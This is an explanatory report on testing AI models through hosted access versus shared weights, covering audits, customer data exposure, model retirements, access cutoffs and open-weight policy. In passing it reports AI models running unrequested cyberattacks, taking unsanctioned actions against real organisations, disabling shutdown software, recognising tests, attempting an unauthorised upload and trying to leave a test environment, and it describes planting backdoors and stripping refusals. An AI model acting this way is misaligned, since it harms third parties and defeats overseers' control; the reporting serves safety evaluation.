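The auditor and the developer also have to decide which safeguards to leave on during testing. AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra ran with the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an attack nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The tests took place in a simulation, and AISI noted that the model may have behaved differently because it spotted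 signs of this.

These figures are useful for judging the damage a weight leak could do, because a leaked copy comes without the developer's filters. Auditors would learn little about that danger from testing the finished product with every filter running. The figures don't show how often a customer of GPT-6 Astra would see such an attack, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block it.

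AISI's December test led to a public disagreement over this distinction. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Both can be true, because AISI measured what the model can do, and a separate test of the released version would be needed to show how well its safeguards hold.

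Removing safeguards also makes a test more dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute deliberately tests models with some filters disabled and with access to the open internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. As with the Hugging Face break-in, keeping the weights on the developer's servers does not protect against such actions.

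### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in "embedded evaluators", outside researchers with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA, signed a vaguer White House document. It contains a voluntary commitment to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

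Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The objection is reasonable because a harsh report could cost Accenture much more than its evaluation fee.

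The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, comes closer to the pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly disagree with those redactions. Other evaluators work under more restrictive terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval to publish.

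METR's team still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, although it may share details when the stakes justify it. METR therefore has much more outside-the-box access than a normal auditor, but not everything an auditor with the full weights would have. For example, it could study the training records behind a suspicious behaviour, but might not learn which part of the network produces it.

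OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He seems right about the wording. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs, which is narrower than an employee's access. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the access may grow.

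One of the four, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. They will have unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and computing power for their own tests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Another of the four, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals. Casper and colleagues proposed this kind of hosted white-box work in 2024, when outside audits of closed models had, as far as the public knew, mostly been limited to inputs and outputs.

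### An audit without the developer's help

Auditors can also test a model as ordinary customers, without negotiating access. The Beijing group Fangcun AI did this with several DeepSeek models between 4 and 25 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun AI tested the same public service that customers used. It received no funding, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, so it was free to choose its tests and publish the results.

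DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017 on 17 October, partway through Fangcun's testing. etnet's *【ＡＩ】機構：DeepSeek新模型安全表現改善，惟仍存失控越權風險* (2026) lists it as one of four versions that Fangcun compared, which probably explains why testing began before its release. If DeepSeek had updated the model without changing its name, Fangcun could have unknowingly mixed results from two versions.

The new version did better than earlier ones in several of the 34 evaluations. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when testers explicitly instructed it to allow the shutdown. About 18 runs with that instruction and 18 without would normally be enough to detect a gap that wide, so even a small group with a customer account can find effects like this one.

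Fangcun also reported that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. An auditor who can only query the model can't easily check this, because they would need a realistic test that the model doesn't recognise. An auditor with access to the activations could look for a pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether the 39% changes. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that limited access to the internals of closed models can hold back independent researchers, while open weights give them more to examine.

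## What customers must trust, and what they lose

An auditor who tests a hosted model shows the developer their questions, but a hospital or bank may also have to show it private information about patients or customers. If the developer won't send out weights, the customer can't run the test on its own machines, so it has to trust the developer to keep that information confidential. It also has to trust that the model will still be available and behave the same way when the customer needs it.

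### What leaves the hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to test whether a new model can spot dangerous drug combinations in discharge letters by sending it 500 letters a day for three weeks. Each request contains a letter, an instruction and the hospital's access key. The answer is confidential too, because it names the patient's drugs and often reveals the illness. If a pharmacist asks a follow-up question, the software normally sends the letter again with the earlier answer, because the model keeps no memory between requests. If the hospital lets the model search its record system, laboratory results and older letters can also leave the hospital.

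Encryption protects the text on its way to the developer, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can use it. From then on, anyone with enough access to the server can read it. That may include the developer's engineers, the staff who investigate misuse, and employees of the cloud company that owns the machines. A reseller that forwards the requests can read them too. Copies may also end up in error logs and backups that people don't think of as holding medical records.

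The hospital can reduce the risk by removing names, addresses and dates of birth, although a letter about a rare disease in a small town may still identify the patient. It can also send invented letters, but these tend to be tidier than real ones, so the model may do better on them than it would in practice. A sensible plan is to start with invented letters and send real ones only if the model passes. A bank that wants to test payment software has fewer options, because the source code it needs to test is also what it needs to keep secret.

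### How long the text stays

The damage from a break-in at the provider depends partly on how much old text the intruder finds. If the hospital sends *r* letters a day for *D* days, and the provider deletes each letter after *T* days, the total exposure is

*r* × *D* × *T* letter-days.

The table applies this to 500 letters a day for 21 days. The retention periods are examples, not any provider's terms.

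| Provider deletes each letter after | Most letters stored at once | Last letter deleted on day | Exposure in letter-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 500 | 22 | 10,500 |
| 7 days | 3,500 | 28 | 73,500 |
| 30 days | 10,500 | 51 | 315,000 |
| 1 year | 10,500 | 386 | 3,832,500 |

If an intruder is equally likely to copy the store on any day, the expected number of stolen letters is proportional to the figure in the last column. Cutting retention from 30 days to one cuts the expected loss by a factor of 30. Shorter retention helps much less against an intruder who stays on the server and reads each letter as it arrives.

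Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider promises to keep no copy of the text once it has sent the answer. This conflicts with some of the monitoring that makes hosting attractive to developers, because a provider can't check conversations afterwards or compare a user's sessions if it has deleted the text. It could screen each request as it arrives and keep only the verdict, or it could make an exception and keep flagged text. The hospital should ask about that exception before it signs, because a letter about a poisoning could easily trigger a filter meant for chemical weapons. An employee of the developer might then read the letter, and the developer might keep it much longer than other letters.

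A customer may also get its promise about data retention from an intermediary. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reports that developers liked the programming tool Cursor partly for its zero-retention arrangements. SpaceX bought the company behind Cursor in August 2026. Customers who had trusted Cursor with their code now had to trust an owner they hadn't chosen, even though a takeover doesn't by itself cancel such arrangements.

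### Promises the hospital can check

If the provider breaks a contractual promise not to read the letters, the hospital can sue, provided it finds out, but compensation doesn't make a diagnosis secret again. A technical limit stops the provider from reading the letters even if it wants to. Ordinary hosting has no such limit, because the model needs readable text. Confidential computing is an attempt to add one.

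| Arrangement | What the provider promises | What the hospital can check itself | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on customer data | Not to use the letters to improve its models | Whether a later model repeats a planted phrase, though a model that doesn't repeat it proves little | The provider's handling of its training data |
| Zero retention | To keep no copy after answering | Whether anybody uses a planted web link or password | That no log or backup holds a copy |
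| Regional hosting | To store and process the letters in a named region | The location of the server that first receives them | Where that server forwards them, and who can log in from abroad |
| Machines reserved for one customer | Not to mix its traffic with other customers' | Very little | The provider's staff |
| Self-hosting on an isolated network | Nothing about confidentiality | Whether any connection leads out of the network | Its own staff and equipment |

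HD Moore's experiment with planted links and login details shows what a customer can and can't learn by testing a service. It identified companies that opened the links, but it couldn't detect a company that stored the text without using it.

It is just as hard for customers to check where their data goes. South Korea's data protection authority removed DeepSeek's chatbot from local app stores in February 2025, after the government discovered that the company was sending user data to firms in China and the US without consent. The app returned after DeepSeek dealt with the complaint. SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* points out that users had no way of knowing about the transfers until regulators discovered them. A regional-hosting agreement would give a hospital grounds to sue over such transfers, but it wouldn't help the hospital detect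 them. It also wouldn't shield the provider from orders by its home government.

"Private cloud" can mean that the weights run in the hospital's own cloud account, which the hosted-only rule forbids, or that the developer runs machines reserved for the hospital, which the rule allows. Reserved machines make it less likely that another customer will accidentally see the letters, but the developer can still read them.

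The terms of an early test may also differ from those on the provider's website. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company typically relies on custom contracts with large partners. A big bank can therefore negotiate who may read its prompts and how soon the provider must report a break-in, while a small hospital probably has to accept the standard terms.

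### What a hosted trial can't measure

A customer that plans to run the finished model itself, once the developer sells copies or publishes the weights, can't learn everything it needs to know from a hosted trial. The trial tests the whole service, which may include web search, filters and instructions that the developer adds to each request, and none of these come with the weights. Some hospitals and banks run sensitive programs on networks with no outside connection. They can ask the developer to switch off web search for the trial, but they still won't learn whether the model works with their own software, or whether it fails when it can't reach outside addresses.

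Speed depends on the hardware. To produce each token, a machine has to read the weights from its memory, so for a single conversation

tokens per second ≤ *B* / *S*,

where *B* is the number of gigabytes the machine can read per second and *S* is the size of the weights it needs for each token. On a machine that reads 1,000 GB per second, a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each (140 GB) can produce about 7 tokens per second. At 4 bits (35 GB), it can produce about 29. An answer of 600 tokens would then take at least 84 seconds or 21 seconds. (Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, which makes them faster than their file size suggests.) A hosted trial tells the hospital none of this, because the developer's machines may be much faster, and the waiting time also includes the network and the queue. If the hospital can only afford the 4-bit version, the trial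 may not even measure the right answers, since the developer may have been running the model at full precision.

The developer can also replace the model after the trial. OpenAI scheduled the removal of GPT-5 and several related models from its API for 11 December 2026. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), the company gave six months' notice, after which requests for these models return an error. Customers' fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so a hospital that spent six months approving it could have used it for about ten months.

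Google handles some retirements differently. From 1 December it redirects requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones with different prices and behaviour, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). This keeps the customer's software running, but for a hospital it may be more dangerous than returning an error. A pharmacist who sees an error knows that something is wrong, while a new model that misses different drug combinations looks just like the old one. The hospital can protect itself by testing the service every day on a few hundred letters with known answers.

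Replacing a model costs customers money, even with good notice. A customer using 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens a month would pay $45 for GPT-5 mini, but $150 for GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends. GPT-6 Luna would cost $15, but it might not be good enough. At these prices, checking the new model's answers would cost a hospital much more than the tokens. The recommendation can also change while the customer is checking. On 13 November TecAdmin's list of replacements for the GPT-5 family included GPT-6.1 Sol, but by the start of December OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.2 Sol for GPT-5 users.

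A customer with its own copy can keep using an old model for as long as its hardware lasts, but it also keeps the old model's faults.

### When access stops

In 2026 a developer's filters, a government and a business dispute each cut customers off from hosted models or threatened to.

After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company couldn't use hosted models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it first tried leading models through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers, and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also meant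 that the analysis didn't send any of the stolen credentials referenced in the log outside its systems.

Hugging Face runs a library of open-weight models, so the story suits its business. But it wrote that it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and it only recommends that, before an attack, defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves. A developer could avoid some of these refusals by exempting vetted security teams from its filters, as Anthropic does for some organisations. The teams would need to arrange this in advance, and they would still have to send the credentials to the developer.

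Running such a model takes hardware that many victims don't have. In the comments below the disclosure, one reader asked whether a model with 27 billion weights would be enough for a small organisation. Another claimed that four small desktop machines could run GLM-5.2 itself, though nobody there reported testing this. SAN reports that Nvidia, which sells the chips such defenders would need, responded to the break-in by forming an alliance with 36 other companies to share open models and security tools, so that defenders don't depend on a single vendor.

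The US government caused the second interruption. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Presumably it couldn't sort its users by nationality that quickly. Its other models stayed online. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

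Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass a safeguard, but the letter gave no details. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. He found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, was still offline.

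The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. A three-week hospital test that started on 12 June would have lost 18 of its 21 days. OpenAI also restricted access that month at the government's request, offering GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved, about 20 at first.

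A copy of the weights would have helped some customers more than others. An American hospital could have used its staff records to block foreign employees from the model and kept using it. A bank in Frankfurt could also have kept its copy running, but the directive might have made that illegal. Self-hosting therefore protects a customer from a sudden technical shutdown, but does not exempt it from the law that led to the shutdown.

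The Cursor dispute moved more slowly. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it planned to stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI wrote that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. It gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, but said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

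OpenAI never carried out the shutoff. It extended access when the deadline came and, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, set no new date. On 2 December the companies announced an agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions stronger protections for how the models and their outputs can be used. Neither company disclosed the price, and Clubic notes that the protections have barely been described.

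Through no fault of their own, Cursor's users spent three months not knowing whether they would keep a tool they relied on. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell wrote that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Still, the damage would have been limited, since Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%, because Cursor also offered other companies' models. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the tool by paying for their own keys. The hospital could copy both precautions by testing a second model alongside its first choice, and by buying access directly from the developer so that a dispute with an intermediary doesn't affect it.

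### The work that comes with a copy

Self-hosting gives the hospital more control, but also work that the developer would otherwise do. Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint paper on open-weight models sorts the dangers into five categories and 30 specific types. According to Help Net Security, the controls they recommend include filtering inputs, checking outputs, limiting who can use the model and how much, and human oversight. The companies also advise customers to watch for newly discovered weaknesses, because attackers may read the same reports.

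Which controls a customer needs depends on the test. If ten pharmacists use the model on an isolated network, the hospital hardly needs to worry about a stranger misusing it. If the hospital later puts the model on a public website, it needs the full set of controls. Michael Scovetta of Microsoft similarly says that a company first has to understand what it uses the model for and what could go wrong in that use.

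A self-hosting customer also has to make sure it has the right file. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend that publishers sign their models cryptographically, so that a customer can confirm that nobody has changed the file since it was signed. Testing the model's behaviour is no substitute, because an altered model may contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's small Qwen models using a public dataset and a rented graphics card. When the altered model ran in a programming tool and the trigger appeared, it disclosed the project's credentials. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights.

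These attacks are a bigger problem for public downloads than for the copy in a private test. The hospital would get its file straight from the developer, so an attacker would have to break into either one's systems or intercept the delivery. A signature would reveal a swapped file, but not a fault the developer had trained into the model. A hosted model could have the same fault.

### A self-hosted model that tried to upload a file

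The Canadian developer Cohere challenged the idea that self-hosting keeps data in-house. In October 2026 it ran Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a closed test system and asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reports that the model instead tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The test system blocked the attempt.

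The file held only a fixed test string. Franzen (2026) reports in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the model had looked through temporary files and network settings before the upload, but didn't try to send what it had found. Cohere saw this behaviour less than once in 100,000 calls. When Cohere repeated the prompt, the model wrote the rule as asked.

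A rare behaviour can still matter on a large system. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* relays Cohere's estimate that there could be up to 100 attempts a week on a service with 10 million weekly agent actions. The hospital's much smaller test would involve 21,000 actions, at two per letter, so the chance of at least one attempt would be below 19%. That figure is probably too high, because Cohere's rate comes from a security task about downloads, and there is less need for network commands when reading discharge letters.

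Critics objected to Cohere's interpretation more than to its record of the event. The task concerned curl, a common program for transferring files, so a related command isn't very surprising. Some thought the model was testing whether its rule would catch harmless activity, although the rule was supposed to detect a download, not an upload. A more convincing explanation is that Alibaba trained the model in practice environments that saved files to Alibaba's own cloud. The model would then have learned to save files there by default, as The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* explains. Cohere accepts that the behaviour may be left over from training.

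Cohere's follow-up tests are weaker evidence. Cohere gave the model the beginning of a suspicious command, and the model sometimes completed it with Alibaba's addresses. This shows what the model does when steered, not how often it would do so unprompted. Cohere also published no comparable results for its own models or anyone else's, so nobody can tell whether Qwen is unusual. When Franzen's publication checked the storage address, the server's response indicated that the address didn't exist, though it may have existed during the test.

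Cohere competes with Alibaba for business customers and presents itself as the safer supplier, so it gains from the alarm. But it published the model's raw output and a script for repeating the test, so others can check its account.

The test also gives hospitals some reassurance. The upload failed because the test system had no internet connection, and the same precaution would block an upload caused by a leftover habit, a deliberate backdoor or an ordinary mistake. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang recommends treating an open model like any other program downloaded from the internet. A customer that moves the weights to its own machine but leaves that machine online hasn't made sure that its records stay inside.

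### Developers that still send copies

Some developers still sell private deployment. Cohere advertises it for customers' own premises and for isolated virtual private clouds, which are closed-off sections of a cloud company's network. It also sells Model Vault, a service that runs models on a dedicated platform. If Cohere adopted the hosted-only rule, it could keep Model Vault as long as it controlled the machines, but it would have to stop supplying weights to customers' premises.

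A developer that sells copies needs terms for leaks, and money alone can't cover the risk. Suppose a leak would cost the developer $50 million, the customer has a 2% chance of causing one, and the contract limits the customer's liability to $5 million. If *p* is the chance of a leak, *L* the loss and *c* the limit, the developer's expected loss is

*p*(*L* − *c*) = 0.02 × ($50 million − $5 million) = $900,000.

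These figures are all invented. The developer would have to earn more from sending the copy than from a hosted test, by at least the amount of its expected loss. Raising the liability limit to the full $50 million would reduce that expected loss to zero only if the hospital could pay, and few could. Stability AI's research licence for SDXL 0.9 required recipients to cover certain legal costs, but such a term gives the developer little protection if the recipient is a graduate student.

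The developer's risk is much lower for an old or small model. If a leak would cost only $6 million, the expected loss falls to $20,000, and private deployment may well be worth offering. A developer could therefore keep its newest model on its own servers and still send hospitals an earlier one.

The terms should also cover prompt notice of leaks. A developer that learns of a leak within an hour may be able to get a download link removed before many people have used it. But a customer that faces a $5 million bill has a reason not to report the leak. The contract could reduce the bill for customers that report a leak at once and let the developer inspect the machines if it suspects one.

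The hospital needs terms of its own. If the model had to contact the developer's server regularly to confirm its licence, as some software does, the developer could disable it remotely, and it wouldn't run on an isolated network. A licence file that expires on a fixed date would suit a three-week test better. The hospital could run the model without an outside connection, and the developer would have some assurance that an honest customer would stop using it on time. A dishonest customer could remove the expiry check unless the developer had sealed the copy.

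## What hosted-only testing does to openness

A hospital that can't get a copy of the model for its test may still get one later. If the developer plans to publish the weights after testing, hosted-only testing delays openness by the length of the test. If the developer never publishes them, hosted access replaces openness, and anyone who wants to study or adapt the model will always need the developer's cooperation.

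### A delay of 23 days

Mistral Large 4 is an example of the first case. Mistral's *Changelog* (2026) lists the public preview under 6 October, with a note that open weights were "coming soon". Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gives 27 October as the planned date for the weights. They appeared two days later, on 29 October, but Lautier notes that Mistral had only promised them by the end of the month.

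On 6 October Mistral was still working on the model. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* quotes the company as saying that the reinforcement learning run behind the preview was "still in flight". (In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.) Mistral also wanted to complete security tests before it published anything. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, it set up two services for this period: a public one, where it monitored use and automatically blocked malicious requests, and a private one, where selected cybersecurity companies and government authorities could test the model's hacking abilities in more depth. Mistral did not present the delay as protection against leaks.

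The published weights include the three further weeks of training that raised Large 4's programming score, so they differ from those behind the preview.

The delay was short compared with a model's working life. Mistral released its previous large model, Large 3, on 2 December 2025 and set its deprecation date, when a developer starts advising customers to move to a newer model, for 31 October 2026. A 23-day wait would have used up about 7% of those 333 days. Researchers who published measurements of the preview have a more lasting problem, because Mistral released the weights of the improved version and nobody can use that download to check a result from 10 October.

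A leak during the preview would probably have done Mistral little harm. The leaked model would have been unfinished, and within three weeks anyone could download a better one for free. Mistral also wants copies to spread, because that makes it harder to cut off access to the model.

The main risk was that the security tests would find something serious. Mistral admits that Large 4 could make real attacks easier, and says it adjusted the safeguards to account for this. Cybernews reports that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Reuters the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, which Mistral had expected and was able to prevent. If the partners had found a worse problem, Mistral could have postponed publication, provided nobody had already leaked the weights.

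### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek became popular largely because businesses could download its models, but it may keep some future ones on its own servers. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, approval to offer a model through its website or API doesn't automatically allow the company to publish the weights. DeepSeek writes that the question is usually which channel to release a model through and on what conditions, and rarely whether to release it.

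The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek will compare each new model with existing ones in each area separately, because a model with mediocre overall scores can still be very good at one dangerous task. Inc. Russia describes the three levels.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
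|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | The standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight models, but below the leading closed ones | A further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee; DeepSeek may publish in stages |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

If DeepSeek can't show that margin, it may delay publication, release a different version or restrict particular abilities. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, have already released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities.

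DeepSeek plans to test models it may release for download with its online service's protections switched off. This is the right starting point, since a downloaded copy comes without them. But users also remove the refusals trained into the model. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version altered in this way. A realistic test would therefore include trying to remove the refusals.

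DeepSeek's stated reasons for the policy are that people could do harm with a powerful model and that control of it could be lost. DeepSeek can watch requests and update safeguards on its own service, but not on other people's machines. Although this reasoning isn't about whether customers can keep a file secret, it also supports hosted-only testing of the riskiest models, because a tester who leaks a model too dangerous to publish does the same damage as publishing it would.

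The levels depend partly on what competitors do. Suppose the best open-weight model passes 60% of a set of hacking tests and the best closed one passes 85%. A DeepSeek model that passes 86% is at L3. If an American company then releases a closed model that passes 95%, the DeepSeek model drops to L2, although it is as dangerous as before.

Comparing a model with other open-weight models makes more sense, because attackers can already download those, and another one of similar strength adds little to what they can do. A stronger closed model gives attackers less freedom, since its developer can filter requests and ban users. DeepSeek's policy could therefore relax the conditions for publishing a model just because a rival had released a better closed one.

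Outsiders may also find it hard to tell how strictly DeepSeek applies the policy. DeepSeek only has to document the safety margin internally, and it says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. Chinese developers have published few safety results so far. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety tests for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

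DeepSeek hasn't said it will close any particular model, and it still defends open weights as useful for research, competition and independent safety checks. If it does close one, customers who need to keep their data in-house could turn to Alibaba or Moonshot, but those companies' models wouldn't help researchers who want to study the one DeepSeek closed.

### What researchers lose without the weights

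The most basic loss is the ability to repeat a result. Mistral released version 4.0 of OCR 4, a model that reads text from scanned documents, on 23 June 2026. On 16 July it released 4.1 and redirected the general name "mistral-ocr-4" to the new version. On 29 September it announced that it would retire 4.0 the next day, so anyone who relied on that version had one day to finish. A historian who had scanned an archive through the API in early July and wanted to check a strange reading in October would have had to use a different model. If the historian's program used the general name, it would have switched models in mid-July without any change to its code. The changelog records the retirement but does not mention any study that failed because of it.

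Large 3 is different because Mistral published its weights on Hugging Face. Mistral (2025) marks the model as deprecated and directs customers to Large 4, but anyone with suitable hardware can keep running Large 3, whatever Mistral does with the hosted version.

A hosted model can also give different results while its weights stay the same. In November 2024 Mistral changed the way several of its models handled temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely next token. If token *i* has the score *sᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, the model chooses the token with probability

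*pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) / ∑ⱼ exp(*sⱼ*/*T*).

A lower temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. Mistral multiplied the customer's setting by 0.43. Suppose a model has two possible answers and picks "line 14" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. After the change, a customer who still set the temperature to 1 would get "line 14" 88% of the time. A researcher who repeated an old experiment with the old settings could easily conclude that Mistral had retrained the model. The changelog explains this change, but a researcher using a hosted service relies on the developer to announce every such change. A researcher with a downloaded copy controls the temperature and the rest of the software.

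A developer that never publishes weights could reduce this loss by keeping old versions available to researchers for several years. It would have to pay to store and run them, though demand for a retired model would be small. Researchers would also have to trust that the company had not changed the weights or the surrounding software.

Access to a model's weights also lets researchers study its internals without asking its developer. The 2026 AuditBench experiment, for example, used an open-weight model, and its results are useful to companies with closed models too. If the model had been available only on its developer's servers, Sheshadri and colleagues would have needed permission to run the experiment, and so would anyone who wanted to repeat it.

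Adaptation depends even more on the developer's consent, because an outsider may want to turn the model into something its maker wouldn't have built. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*, describes a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that Huawei made with Zhejiang University, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. DeepSeek had published R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone modify it, so Huawei and the university could retrain it to refuse more requests. The new version reportedly blocked nearly all of 14 common types of harmful request, resisted over 40% of jailbreak attempts, and scored within 1% of the original on several capability tests. Huawei and the university then published it for others to use.

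Huawei's definition of "safe" included avoiding content that the Chinese government considers politically sensitive. The freedom to adapt a model therefore doesn't always serve free inquiry. It also lets others remove that censorship, or remove a model's refusals to give weapons instructions.

How much these losses matter depends on the research. A scientist studying how language models in general store facts can use any open-weight model of a suitable size, but one studying why a particular company's model gives dangerous advice about drugs needs that model. Another company's open model may behave quite differently. If the most capable models all stay on their developers' servers, researchers can still study older or weaker ones, but they may miss behaviour that appears only in the strongest.

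### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's response

In July 2026, American companies argued publicly about whether the government should restrict open weights. The immediate cause was Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action, including sanctions against Chinese developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

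On 24 July a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against such restrictions. 25 companies and groups signed at first, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. OpenAI and Google joined later, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign.

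The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. Their best argument against a ban is that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face, for example, had used an open-weight model that month to investigate its own break-in. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and if everyone relies on a few of them, one break-in or mistake can affect many people.

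Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He also thought banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would do little about misuse, because people who want to build weapons are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

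He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and his strongest example is biology. A capable model might let somebody use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw them when it learns of the danger.

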